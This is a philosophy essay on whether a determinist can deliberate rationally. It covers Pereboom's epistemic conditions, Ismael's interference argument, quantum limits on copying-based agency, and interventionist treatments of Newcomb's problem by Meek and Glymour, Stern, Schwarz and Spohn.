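She is sure she won't jump out of the window, but only because she doesn't want to. She is unsure whether there will be a power cut, but she can do nothing to cause one. Only the search sense of "open" distinguishes what she could do from what might merely happen to her.

Her search can also go wrong. If the switch broke overnight, she will count lighting the lamp as an option even though no decision of hers would light it. She may also overlook something she could easily do, such as lighting a candle. So the search determines what she treats as an option, but whether she is right depends on what would happen if she chose it. A critic may add that physical possibility is the only kind that matters, and that a determinist should admit she has no options to deliberate about.

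### Deliberating while believing in determinism

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows by her behaviour that she believes both are possible for her. If "possible" here means physically possible, a determinist contradicts herself every time she deliberates. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, calls this position deliberation-incompatibilism. The position concerns belief in determinism, so it allows that people in a determined world can deliberate rationally as long as they don't believe their world is determined. Deliberation is rational in this sense when the beliefs that bear on the decision are consistent. For example, someone who knows that humans can't fly can't rationally deliberate about whether to walk home or fly.

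Caruso first argues against this position by pointing out that he deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined his choice. He considers this more certain than any philosophical argument to the contrary. But his opponents can accept that he deliberated and reply that his beliefs were inconsistent while he did so. To answer them, he needs to explain what a deliberator has to believe about her options.

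Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom have all proposed that the belief that one's options are open is epistemic. Caruso adopts Pereboom's version. For each act she is considering, the agent must not be certain that she will do it or that she won't. If the act is inconsistent with anything she treats as settled while she deliberates, she must not believe that it is. This matters for determinists because the facts that a person treats as settled might entail that she will leave the lamp off, but she can still deliberate about whether to turn it on as long as she doesn't realize this.

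Van Inwagen's example of a man in a room with two doors makes trouble for this proposal. The man believes one door is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. Nothing he knows rules out his leaving by the left door or by the right one, yet it seems he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin remarks that the man can only deliberate about which handle to try. A determinist seems to be in the same position, since she believes that all her options but one are closed and doesn't know which one is open.

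Kapitan, Nelkin and Pereboom answer with a further condition, that the agent must believe in the efficacy of her deliberation. In Pereboom's version, she must believe of each option that if she judged it best, she would normally do it on that basis. The man in the room doesn't believe this, because he knows that one of the doors is locked and would stop him even if he judged it best to leave that way. The person at the lamp can believe that she would switch it on if she judged that best and leave it off if she judged that best, since only her own preference for light keeps her from leaving it off. Determinism implies that she will make only one of these judgements, but it gives her no reason to doubt either conditional.

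This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. It depends on there being a truth about what would follow from a judgement she will never make, and theories of counterfactuals have to explain that truth. Van Inwagen can still argue on other grounds that determinism takes away the ability to do otherwise, because the reply concerns only what a deliberator has to believe.

### A manipulated deliberator

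Yishai Cohen offered a counterexample to all such accounts in 2018. Betty has to choose between two buttons. The left one pays her $1,000, which she would use to reduce her debts, and the right one sends $1,000 to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin and, depending on how it fell, will act on her brain while she deliberates to make her slightly more or slightly less selfish. She also believes that this will determine which button she presses, but she doesn't know how the coin fell. Cohen stipulates that she satisfies Pereboom's conditions but claims that she cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press.

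Cohen defends this claim with the principle that a person can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit an outcome if she believes that someone else's action will be causally sufficient for it and that she can't influence that action. In his example, Alex is watching a live billiards match on television, and the next shot will pocket either the 14 ball or the 7 ball. It would make no sense for Alex to deliberate about which outcome to permit.

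Cohen then changes Betty's story. In the next version, the neuroscientists programmed her at the start of her life. In another, her community's training shaped her reasoning so that it determines her choice. In the last, she is an ordinary person who believes that the past and the laws of nature determine what she does. Cohen finds no relevant difference between one version and the next, and concludes that belief in determinism rules out rational deliberation. His series imitates an argument by Pereboom about moral responsibility.

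Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate in every version. Alex's decisions have no effect on the billiard balls, but Betty's decision helps cause the button to be pressed. According to Caruso, deliberation requires only that the causal chain pass through the agent's own decision-making and that the act result from her decision. Cohen had foreseen this restriction of his principle and called it ad hoc, though he acknowledged that his opponents would disagree.

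Caruso is right that the restriction is reasonable. The billiards match supports a principle about outcomes that bypass a person's decisions. If the principle also covers outcomes that the person's decisions help to produce, accepting it comes close to assuming what Cohen set out to show, that determinism excludes deliberation.

Another detail of the example may explain why Betty seems unable to deliberate. Cohen stipulates that the neuroscientists don't alter her final judgement about what she has most reason to do, so she could judge it best to help Oxfam and still press the left button. One of the buttons is then like the locked door, because even judging it best would not lead her to press it. Betty satisfies the efficacy condition only because it is limited to normal circumstances, and she believes that hers are not normal. Ordinary determinism gives people no reason to expect a gap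 between what they judge best and what they do. The same detail suggests that Caruso's requirement is too weak, since the causal chain passes through Betty's decision even when it bypasses her judgement.

Caruso doesn't think rational deliberation is enough for moral responsibility. He believes nobody in a determined world deserves blame in the most basic sense, because deserving it would require more control than deliberation does.

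### Probabilities for one's own acts

On Pereboom's account, a deliberator cannot be certain of what she will do, but she can think that she will probably switch on the lamp. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn rejected even this, holding that a person who is deliberating assigns no probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

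One argument for the thesis relies on the connection between probabilities and bets. Normally, someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains thinks that rain is 70% likely. But suppose a ticket pays if its buyer switches on a lamp, and leaving the lamp off is worth 30 cents more to her than switching it on. If the ticket costs $99 and pays $100, she should buy it and switch on the lamp, because the $1 she gains is worth more than the 30 cents she loses. If it costs 75 cents and pays $1, she should refuse it, because winning would bring her only 25 cents. No probability could explain why she accepts a price of 99% of the prize but refuses one of 75%. Her bets depend on how much she would gain by winning and on which act she prefers, so they don't measure how likely she thinks either act is.

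Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless. To choose well, the person needs to know what would follow from each act, and it doesn't matter how likely she is to perform it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in a 2002 paper and concluded that a person can deliberate about a choice and still predict what she will choose. The betting argument is weak if beliefs can exist without a bet that measures them. Offering her a ticket changes what she has reason to do, so it interferes with the belief it was supposed to measure. A friend who has seen her switch on the lamp on nine mornings out of ten can bet on her choice without this problem. She remembers the same mornings, so it would be strange if her friend had a well-founded opinion about what she will do and she had none.

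Whether an agent's probabilities for her own acts are useless depends on the decision theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that the standard theory in economics assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts, which it treats as functions from states to consequences. EDT as Richard Jeffrey developed it and Lewis's version of CDT both treat acts as propositions that can have probabilities. EDT seems to need these probabilities because calculating a probability conditional on an act normally requires dividing by the probability of that act, which the person at the lamp can't do if she has no probability for her decision.

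Alan Hájek makes a broader complaint in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*. If Levi and Spohn were right, probabilities would be missing whenever someone deliberated rationally, which would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability, the rule for updating on evidence and decision theory itself. He thinks their thesis is false and these foundations are safe. Vavova reports in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek also considers its consequences absurd and the arguments for it bad. A defender of the thesis could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The deliberating person could then judge how likely the street is to be lit if she switches on her lamp, without judging how likely she is to switch it on.

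Joyce (2009) argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that probabilities for acts can also be useful in CDT. He discusses Andy Egan's example of a man deciding whether to shoot a king. A hit would be worth 10 to him, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Some people have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and everyone else would hit. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, and of those without it, 10% do. The man initially thinks he has the lesion with probability 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

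That calculation leaves out evidence the man gains as he deliberates. He starts with a probability of only 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28 that he will shoot. When he notices that shooting looks better, he has reason to think he will shoot, which is evidence that he has the lesion and would miss. Joyce argues that he should act only after taking into account all the available information about what his acts would cause, including information about his own inclinations. He should therefore keep revising his probabilities until they stop changing. At that point, the probability that he has the lesion is 0.5, and shooting and not shooting are both worth 0.

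The probability that he will shoot then depends on how he thinks of his own choice. If he believes the lesion doesn't limit his choice, he will keep the probabilities of the lesion given each act fixed at their initial values, and the probability of shooting will be 0.6. If he thinks the lesion partly causes his choice, he will keep the figures of 70% and 10% fixed, and the probability of shooting will be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Joyce associates the first approach with a libertarian conception of free will and the second with a compatibilist one, on which freedom doesn't require indeterminism. He prefers the compatibilist approach for this example but says he has no principled argument against the other.

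Joyce also accepts part of Levi and Spohn's thesis. In his account, the probabilities are predictions while the man deliberates, but at the end of deliberation they measure the strength of his motives. The man can believe that 40% of people with his motives shoot without believing that there is a 0.4 probability that he will. Liu and Price also think the thesis is partly right, and they attribute some of the apparent disagreement to differences in terminology. A prediction of one's own act does seem unusual, because the person who makes it can also make it true or false.

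### Predictions that change what they predict

Ismael builds an account of the open future on this point. Imagine a computer that contains every known physical fact and displays the answer to any question. Someone asks it whether it is about to display "no". If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the right answer was "no". The question is about an ordinary physical fact, which another computer could report correctly. This computer fails because displaying an answer changes the fact the answer describes. Ismael calls this interference.

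Her other example is a simple deterministic switch. Someone offers you $10,000 if you can predict whether it will go up or down, and the bet costs $1. You have to reveal your prediction to the switch, which then does the opposite. Let x be 1 if you predict "up" and 0 if you predict "down", and let y be 1 if the switch goes up and 0 if it goes down. Then y = 1 − x, and you win only if y = x. Neither value of x satisfies both equations, so you will lose even if you know exactly how the switch works. An observer who keeps his prediction to himself can predict correctly, because if he knows that you will say "up", he knows that the switch will go down.

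Computer science has a result with the same form. Suppose a program could always predict whether any given program will eventually stop. One could then write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. That is a contradiction, so no such predictor exists. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), observes that people usually resolve problems of this kind by denying either the assumption that the prediction is always available or the assumption that the subject can always rebel against it. The halting problem is an argument against the first assumption. It doesn't show that programs are undetermined, since each one either stops or runs forever.

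Ismael thinks people are in a similar position when they try to predict their own choices. A person who has settled on the cautious option may do the opposite when her partner says he knew she would choose it. Interference can also make a prediction come true, as when an insecure man drives away the lover he expects to lose. If the switch copied predictions instead of reversing them, y would equal x and every prediction would be correct.

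Ismael describes the structure with a causal model. Some features of an agent's history influence her action only through her decision, while others, such as hunger or weakness of will, can influence it directly. To predict her action, the agent has to predict her decision. But at the time of deciding, "I will decide to switch on the lamp" amounts to deciding to do so, and it is true because she decides it. Ismael concludes that the agent can ignore evidence about what she will decide. Once she has decided, the earlier factors that work only through her decision give her no further information about what she will do.

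This works best when the action reliably follows the decision. Ismael mentions people who decide to stop gambling and never stop. Someone who has often resolved to stop and failed should take that into account, perhaps by leaving her bank card at home. Askell sees no fallacy in using beliefs about how one will act to help decide how to act.

Interference alone doesn't explain why only the future seems open, because the point about self-reference applies equally to the past and the future. Ismael explains the asymmetry using thermodynamics. If the early universe had very low entropy, meaning roughly that it was highly ordered, the present will contain many traces of the past and few of the future. A person who walks across a beach can expect footprints afterwards, not before. Her actions therefore interfere with her beliefs about later events, but this leaves open whether every kind of influence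 on the past is ruled out.

### How much of this is ignorance

Ismael denies that the openness she describes is merely a lack of knowledge. If someone turns on the light to check whether the children are asleep, the light may wake them, but there was already a fact about whether they were asleep. She thinks a decision is different because there is no fact well defined independently of the attempt to find it out. She compares this to reaching for a floating object when the movement of the arm pushes it away.

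She is right that this isn't ordinary ignorance, which more information would remove. The person betting on the switch may know everything about its mechanism and still be unable to predict correctly. But the examples concern what someone inside the situation can predict, and they don't show that more than one outcome is physically possible. Rovelli interprets interference in this more limited way. Nobody can undermine a true prediction, so if an agent is free to undermine any prediction she has, her knowledge must be incomplete. In a determined world, interference then produces ignorance that the agent can't remove while she is deciding. This supports Pereboom's account, because a determinist's uncertainty about her own choice need not be due to her happening to know too little.

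The strength of the effect depends on how the person responds to predictions. If she always does the opposite, as the switch does, no definite prediction that she hears will be correct. If she wants to read and a friend tells her that she will switch on the lamp, she will probably agree and switch it on. A probabilistic prediction can be correct even for a contrary person. Suppose that when she hears that the probability of her switching on the lamp is p, she switches it on with probability 1 − p. A prediction of 50% is then accurate, and telling her doesn't change that.

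The cooperative reader is a problem for the idea that interference makes something an option. Her friend's prediction is stable and she may be almost sure that it is correct, but she still has the option of leaving the lamp off. Ismael can reply that she could overturn the prediction if she wanted to. That is true, but "could" then needs an explanation. In the search sense, it means that her deliberation includes leaving the lamp off and that she would do it if she preferred to. The switch, by contrast, defeats every prediction it receives, but it considers no alternatives and has no options.

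Ismael's strongest claim is that even a materialist should give up the idea of a mind-independent world, because minds and their effects are part of the world. Her argument shows that an agent can't form a complete picture of a future that includes her own choices and treat it as independent of them. It doesn't follow that the history of the world lacks definite content. The next day, the person can describe what she decided and when the lamp came on, and on the block universe view those events were always part of the world's history.

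### Deliberation and copying

The search sense of "could" requires a physical system that can carry out the search. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, derive limits on such systems from the assumption that an agent must copy its model of the world to deliberate. Someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus copies her model of the situation, then imagines walking in one copy and taking the bus in another. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet is worth −10. Walking is then worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, which she can compare with the value of taking the bus. Ordinary computers copy information so easily that people rarely notice. Even looking up the same stored number for two calculations counts as copying in the relevant sense.

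Quantum mechanics forbids this for unknown states. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state 0, in the state 1 or in a superposition a0 + b1, where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. Suppose that a device copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. Quantum evolution is linear, so the device must turn a0 + b1 into a00 + b11. Two separate copies of the original would instead be

(a0 + b1)(a0 + b1) = a²00 + ab01 + ab10 + b²11

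The two results are the same only if a or b is zero, so the device can't copy superpositions. A purely quantum agent in an unknown environment therefore couldn't copy information into its model or make the copies of the model that it needs to compare actions. Approximate copying is possible, but each of two copies matches the original with a fidelity of at most 5/6, and this limit falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A state picked at random would have a fidelity of 1/2 on average.

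Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the environment supplies as many identical states as the agent wants, so the agent can try each action on a separate state. They prove that even then, no quantum operation will always select and perform the better action. In one of their examples, the agent wants a qubit to be in state 0 and can either leave it alone or flip it. The qubit starts in a superposition that would give 0 with probability 0.75 if measured. Leaving it alone is the better action and would keep that probability. The circuit that tests both actions performs a mixture of them and achieves only 0.625.

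These limits don't apply to people or laptops. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, and this process, called decoherence, makes them settle into a particular set of states. An agent that knows which set its environment's states belong to can copy them perfectly and choose the best action every time. The purely quantum agent fails because it can't copy and compare reliably, not because of determinism. Quantum states do evolve deterministically without measurement or collapse, but Adlam and her co-authors, who describe this agent, allow an agent's deliberation to be deterministic or partly random.

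The argument covers only agents that deliberate by modelling alternatives. A thermostat doesn't need to copy a model, and neither does a system that looks up the right action for each situation in a stored table. Adlam and her co-authors answer that such a table would be impossibly large in a complex environment, though this practical objection doesn't apply in a small enough one. But a system that only looked up its next move would not consider any other action, so nothing would be open to it in the search sense.

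## Representing a choice as an intervention

Once the person at the lamp has found her options, she has to work out what each would lead to. She can do this by intervening on her decision in the causal model of her house. But if her world is determined, the arrows that the intervention cuts represent real causes of her decision, and it isn't obvious why she is entitled to cut them.

### Acts and actions

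Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the mathematics of interventions, distinguishes acts from actions in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*. An act is what a person does, as an observer sees it from outside. It is an effect of her beliefs, habits and surroundings, so the observer can try to predict it and use it to learn about those causes. An action is the same behavior as she considers it from inside while she deliberates. She treats it as something she can set freely, and it gives her no evidence because she hasn't performed it yet.

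The observer conditions on the act, using P(y | x), while the agent uses P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone holds X at x "by deliberate action" (Pearl, *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, 1994). Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) describes how Pearl gets from the first probability to the second. An observer starts with a model in which the person's act has causes like everything else, then imagines gaining the power to set that variable at will, replacing its former causes.

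### Newcomb's problem as a causal model

The difference matters most in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would one-box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would two-box. She knows all this, but not which choice it predicted.

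Nozick pointed out that two plausible principles conflict here. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so it is the dominant option. But people who take only the opaque box usually find a million dollars in it, and people who take both usually don't.

A causal model of the problem needs four variables. Disposition is the person's inclination to one-box or two-box at the time when the predictor studies her. It has an arrow to Choice and another to Prediction, and both of these have arrows to Money. Suppose that half of the people who face the boxes have a disposition to one-box, that everyone chooses according to her disposition, and that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 90% of the time. The probability of any complete set of values is then a product with one factor for each variable:

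P(Disposition) × P(Choice | Disposition) × P(Prediction | Disposition) × P(Money | Choice, Prediction)

To calculate what one-boxing would bring about, she operates on this product in three steps:

1. Delete the factor for Choice, which is where the model states how her choice depends on her disposition.
2. Set Choice to one-boxing wherever it occurs in the other factors.
3. Recompute the probabilities of whatever lies downstream of Choice, which here is only Money.

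The intervention doesn't change the factors for Disposition and Prediction. If she adds up the new product over all values of Money, the last factor sums to 1 and leaves P(Disposition) × P(Prediction | Disposition), as before. Every variable that isn't downstream of the choice, including those upstream, therefore keeps its probabilities. The procedure guarantees this for every model, so the result doesn't depend on observing what happens to predictions when people choose.

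Conditioning leaves all four factors in place. If she one-boxes, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.9, and if she two-boxes, with probability 0.1:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Under an intervention, the million is there with probability 0.5 whichever option she sets:

- One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
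- Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT recommends two-boxing. CDT does so whatever the probability p that the million is there, because intervening gives an expected p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing. Conditioning favours one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than chance. With these amounts of money, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

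### What licenses the cut

One possible justification for treating a choice as an intervention is Levi and Spohn's thesis that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. An arrow from Disposition to Choice requires a probability for each choice given each disposition. If a deliberating person has no such probabilities, her model can't contain the arrow, and Choice has no causes in the model. But this justification depends on the thesis, which Rabinowicz and Hájek gave reasons to doubt.

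Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed another answer in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), and most later work on the question starts from it. They argue that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is misplaced, because both sides can use the evidential formula and what they disagree about is whether a person should condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about.

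We can add a variable for the intervention, with an arrow into Choice and no causes of its own. Two paths then connect the intervention to the prediction. One runs through Choice and Disposition, with two arrows meeting at Choice, and the other runs through Choice and Money, with two arrows meeting at Money. The causal Markov condition, an axiom that links causal graphs to probabilities, implies that such a path carries no information unless one already has evidence about the meeting point or something downstream of it. Learning that something outside the model set someone's choice to one-boxing is therefore not evidence of her disposition, although learning only that she one-boxed would be. Conditioning on the intervention gives expected payoffs of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, the figures that CDT uses.

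On this account, a causal decision theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when a person decides, and an evidential decision theorist thinks that none does. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes Meek and Glymour's claim that the two disagree about the causal processes at work when people decide, not about normative principles.

So the person at the boxes has to answer a factual question about herself, whether she is intervening, and it seems that she isn't. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that to represent herself as intervening, she would have to represent the predictor as unable to predict her, and she has no reason to think she is an exception to the predictor's record. Let q be her confidence that her choice is an intervention, and suppose that choosing either way tells her nothing about whether it is. The probability of the million is then 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) if she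 one-boxes and 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q) if she two-boxes. The difference is 0.8(1 − q), which is worth more than $1,000 unless q is at least 0.99875. So she should one-box unless she is almost certain that nothing in the model influences her choice.

Stern describes how interventionists can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors under consideration, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, an agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, however likely it is, and choose for the case in which she is. This restores two-boxing as the rational choice, but the position is hard for a determinist to hold, because she would have to set aside what she believes about every choice she makes. That is more than Pereboom's conditions for rational deliberation require.

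### Evidence that gets past the cut

Another difficulty for Meek and Glymour's proposal is that treating a choice as an intervention doesn't always make the choice uninformative about things it can't affect. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extends their approach to what he calls exotic situations, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers. In these situations, a person has evidence about the outcome of her choice before she makes it.

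In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition can each cause low birthweight, and the baby's prospects are much better if smoking is the cause. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Suppose that the condition has a prior probability of 0.1 and that the baby will be underweight if and only if she smokes or it has the condition. If she intervenes to smoke, the smoking fully accounts for the birthweight, and the probability of the condition stays at 0.1. If she intervenes not to smoke, the condition is certain. The formula therefore gives her a strong reason to start smoking, even though she cannot change the baby's genes.

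The cut fails here because the oracle has told her about the birthweight, which is affected by both her intervention and the genes. Once she knows the birthweight, her intervention gives her evidence about the genes. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern argues that interventionists can still capture causal reasoning in such cases if they adopt a new way of updating on this kind of evidence.

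People rarely have oracles, but they are often unsure which causal model is correct, and this uncertainty can also produce a misleading correlation. Stern imagines two meteorologists, one of whom is right. Both regard rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent, but the pessimist gives each a probability of 0.8 and the optimist gives each 0.4. Someone who trusts them equally will give bad air in Shanghai a probability of 0.6. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, her probability that the pessimist is right should rise to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Her probability of bad air in Shanghai should then rise to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67, even though she is certain that there is no causal connection between the two.

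A person's own interventions can be evidence in the same way. Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a person who considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, she has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of some good outcome, such as staying healthy. Under the second, both chances are 0.1. Smoking has no effect on the outcome under either hypothesis. Yet if she conditions on intervening to smoke, the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if she conditions on intervening not to smoke, it falls to 0.18. According to the evidential formula, she should therefore smoke because of a mere correlation, which is the kind of recommendation that the appeal to interventions was meant to prevent.

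Stern's remedy in 2017, as Schwarz presents it, was to combine interventions with dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K is a causal model, which the person weights by its unconditional probability, as in Lewis's formula:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) Σ Cr(O | do(A) & K) · V(O)

Cr stands for her degrees of belief. In Schwarz's example, the good outcome now has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under either option.

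Stern has since argued that Meek and Glymour's original idea can work without this formula if the chances of choices are limited. Suppose that a choice is genuine only if the existing chances don't favour any of the person's options. Then no hypothesis can give one option a chance of 0.9, and the option she takes is no evidence for one hypothesis over another. Stern finds this view attractive because it solves several problems at once, but leaves open whether to accept it. If "chance" refers to what the complete state of things at 6:00 and the laws make likely, then in a determined world one option has a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. In that case, nobody in such a world ever makes a genuine choice.

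### A fully determined choice

Schwarz also asks whether the interventions the theory needs are available. A 90% accurate predictor may err because it misreads the person's disposition or because the disposition fails to fix her choice. In the model above, every error is a misreading, so the model has no outside influence on Choice that could serve as an intervention. But the person still faces a decision. Schwarz compares her to a robot whose programmers want a theory of rational choice that doesn't depend on the robot's having libertarian free will.

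Outside influences wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the person's muscles sometimes make her reach for one box. These are interventions in the technical sense, since they change her choice and have nothing to do with her disposition. But she doesn't control them, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires. Schwarz concludes that she would be wrong to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that such a fluctuation occurs.

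One can intervene even on a fully determined model, because doing so only requires replacing an equation. In this model, the exogenous (background) variables are the person's disposition and whether the predictor reads it correctly, and together they determine all the other variables.

| Disposition | Predictor's reading | Probability | What she does | Result under do(one box) | Result under do(both boxes) |
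|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Correct | 0.45 | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Wrong | 0.05 | Takes one box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Correct | 0.45 | Takes both | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Wrong | 0.05 | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The averages of the last two columns are $500,000 and $501,000, as before. But half of the weight in the $500,000 average is on people disposed to take both boxes, and under the original equation, Choice = Disposition, none of them takes only one. The intervention therefore sets a value that contradicts the background variables, and the calculation avoids the contradiction only by deleting the equation.

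The calculation therefore describes a modified system, in which something outside the model sets the person's choice without changing her disposition or the prediction. In this system, the prediction matches her choice only half the time. If she is sure that her choice always follows her disposition, she can be sure that the modified system differs from her own situation for at least one of her two options. Setting her choice to the option she would have taken anyway changes nothing, but she doesn't know which option that is.

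A causal decision theorist can reply that this doesn't matter, because working out what a choice would bring about requires only the equation for Money, which is the same in both systems. In every row of the table, taking both boxes adds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist will answer that the comparison relies on cases the agent knows will not occur. The agent gives no credence to one-boxing with a disposition to two-box, yet the calculation gives that case a weight of 0.5. The graph cannot settle this disagreement, since it shows what follows from deleting an equation but not when one may delete it. Other accounts of counterfactuals address what would have to be different for the agent to choose otherwise, such as a small miracle just before the choice.

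Schwarz thinks CDT doesn't need interventions. At the time of the choice, the opaque box either contains the million or doesn't, so the person can use one causal model for each possibility. Within each model, ordinary conditioning on her choice no longer changes the probability of the million. If she gives the two models equal weight, the expected payoff is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, and she has calculated this without cutting any arrow. This is more or less a return to the theories of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

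It avoids the contradiction only if the models leave out whatever determines her choice. By the time she chooses, her disposition, like the million, is no longer a matter of chance. A model that included her disposition would be inconsistent with one of her options, which is the difficulty that Skyrms's hypotheses face in a determined world. Someone who wants to avoid interventions needs a reason to include the million but not the disposition.

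### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Spohn accepted two-boxing from 1976, when he developed his own version of causal decision theory. Defenders of two-boxing have a standard answer to why one-boxers end up richer if two-boxing is rational, which is that the problem rewards irrationality. Spohn came to find this answer self-pitying, and by 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should one-box.

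His argument starts with another puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whatever you do afterwards. But at noon tomorrow you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and if you know that, it seems you can't intend to.

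An ordinary causal model of this puzzle contains the drinking and the scan, with no arrow between them, but leaves out the decision. Spohn distinguishes the action of drinking from the decision to drink, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If you decide before midnight and don't reconsider, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. Deciding to drink therefore gets you $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, so it is the better decision by ordinary causal standards. Spohn calls a graph that includes the agent's own decisions in this way a reflexive decision graph.

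He treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Suppose the person's decision is the common cause of her choice and the prediction. She can then intervene on the decision. Deciding to one-box makes the predictor put the million in the box with probability 0.9, and deciding to two-box does so with probability 0.1. The expected payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as conditioning gave, but here they come entirely from causal arrows that point forward in time.

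The philosopher Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a different graph, in which some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision then causes the choice. A person who is aware of her own decision gets no further information about the unknown factor from what she does with her hands, so she should two-box. Spohn agrees with Eells about that graph but thinks that a different one fits the problem. He makes the contrast with three stories about smoking:

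- If smoking causes cancer, people should not smoke.
- If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, there is no use in abstaining.
- If the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some other route, a rational person will not have the desire, and so will not smoke.

He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the story about the desire, which is why he denies that he has become an evidential decision theorist. He would still advise a person with the gene to smoke if she wants to.

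Spohn also has to explain how the reflexive graph relates to an ordinary one that leaves out the decision. Deleting a common cause from a graph leaves a dependence between its effects, which a new arrow has to represent. Normally the arrow would run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the choice. But the agent cuts every arrow into her choice, so this one would disappear, and nothing in the graph would reflect the common cause. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. He regards this apparent backward causation as a way of representing the omitted decision's influence on both.

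The argument depends on when the decision occurs. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for a decision before midnight, and the scan comes afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, the person may first hear about the boxes after the money is in place. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He compares the commitment to believing there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He admits this may be a weak part of his account, but insists it is the only one.

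The weakness is serious because, if the predictor responded to a lasting trait, that trait is causally prior to anything the person thinks at the boxes. A two-boxer can agree that the trait is worth having and still deny that it decides the question she faces now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, although one-boxing itself remains irrational. Spohn's reply requires that her commitment and her present decision be the same thing, so that she settles the earlier state by deliberating now. This is close to timeless decision theory, which treats the choice as the output of a computation that the predictor also ran. Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* responds to Spohn with a different route to one-boxing, which adds non-causal knowledge to the causal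 graph.

### Intervening on the decision theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institutet places the intervention earlier in the causal chain, on the rule by which people choose. He complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory does better than another without defining "better". He also thinks they fail to separate what a person believes about her situation from what is true of it. His framework uses structural equations to address both problems.

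Each variable in such a model has an error term, which represents all the causes that the model doesn't mention. The error terms together, written ε, determine the value of every other variable. Sjölander identifies an agent with one particular value of ε, and a population of agents with a probability distribution over such values. He then adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows and another, M, for her own model of the world. If U is utility and U(a) is the utility an agent would have if an intervention set her act to a, the theories tell an agent whose model is m to choose the act a that maximizes the following expectations:

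- EDT: E(U | A = a; m)
- CDT: E(U(a); m)
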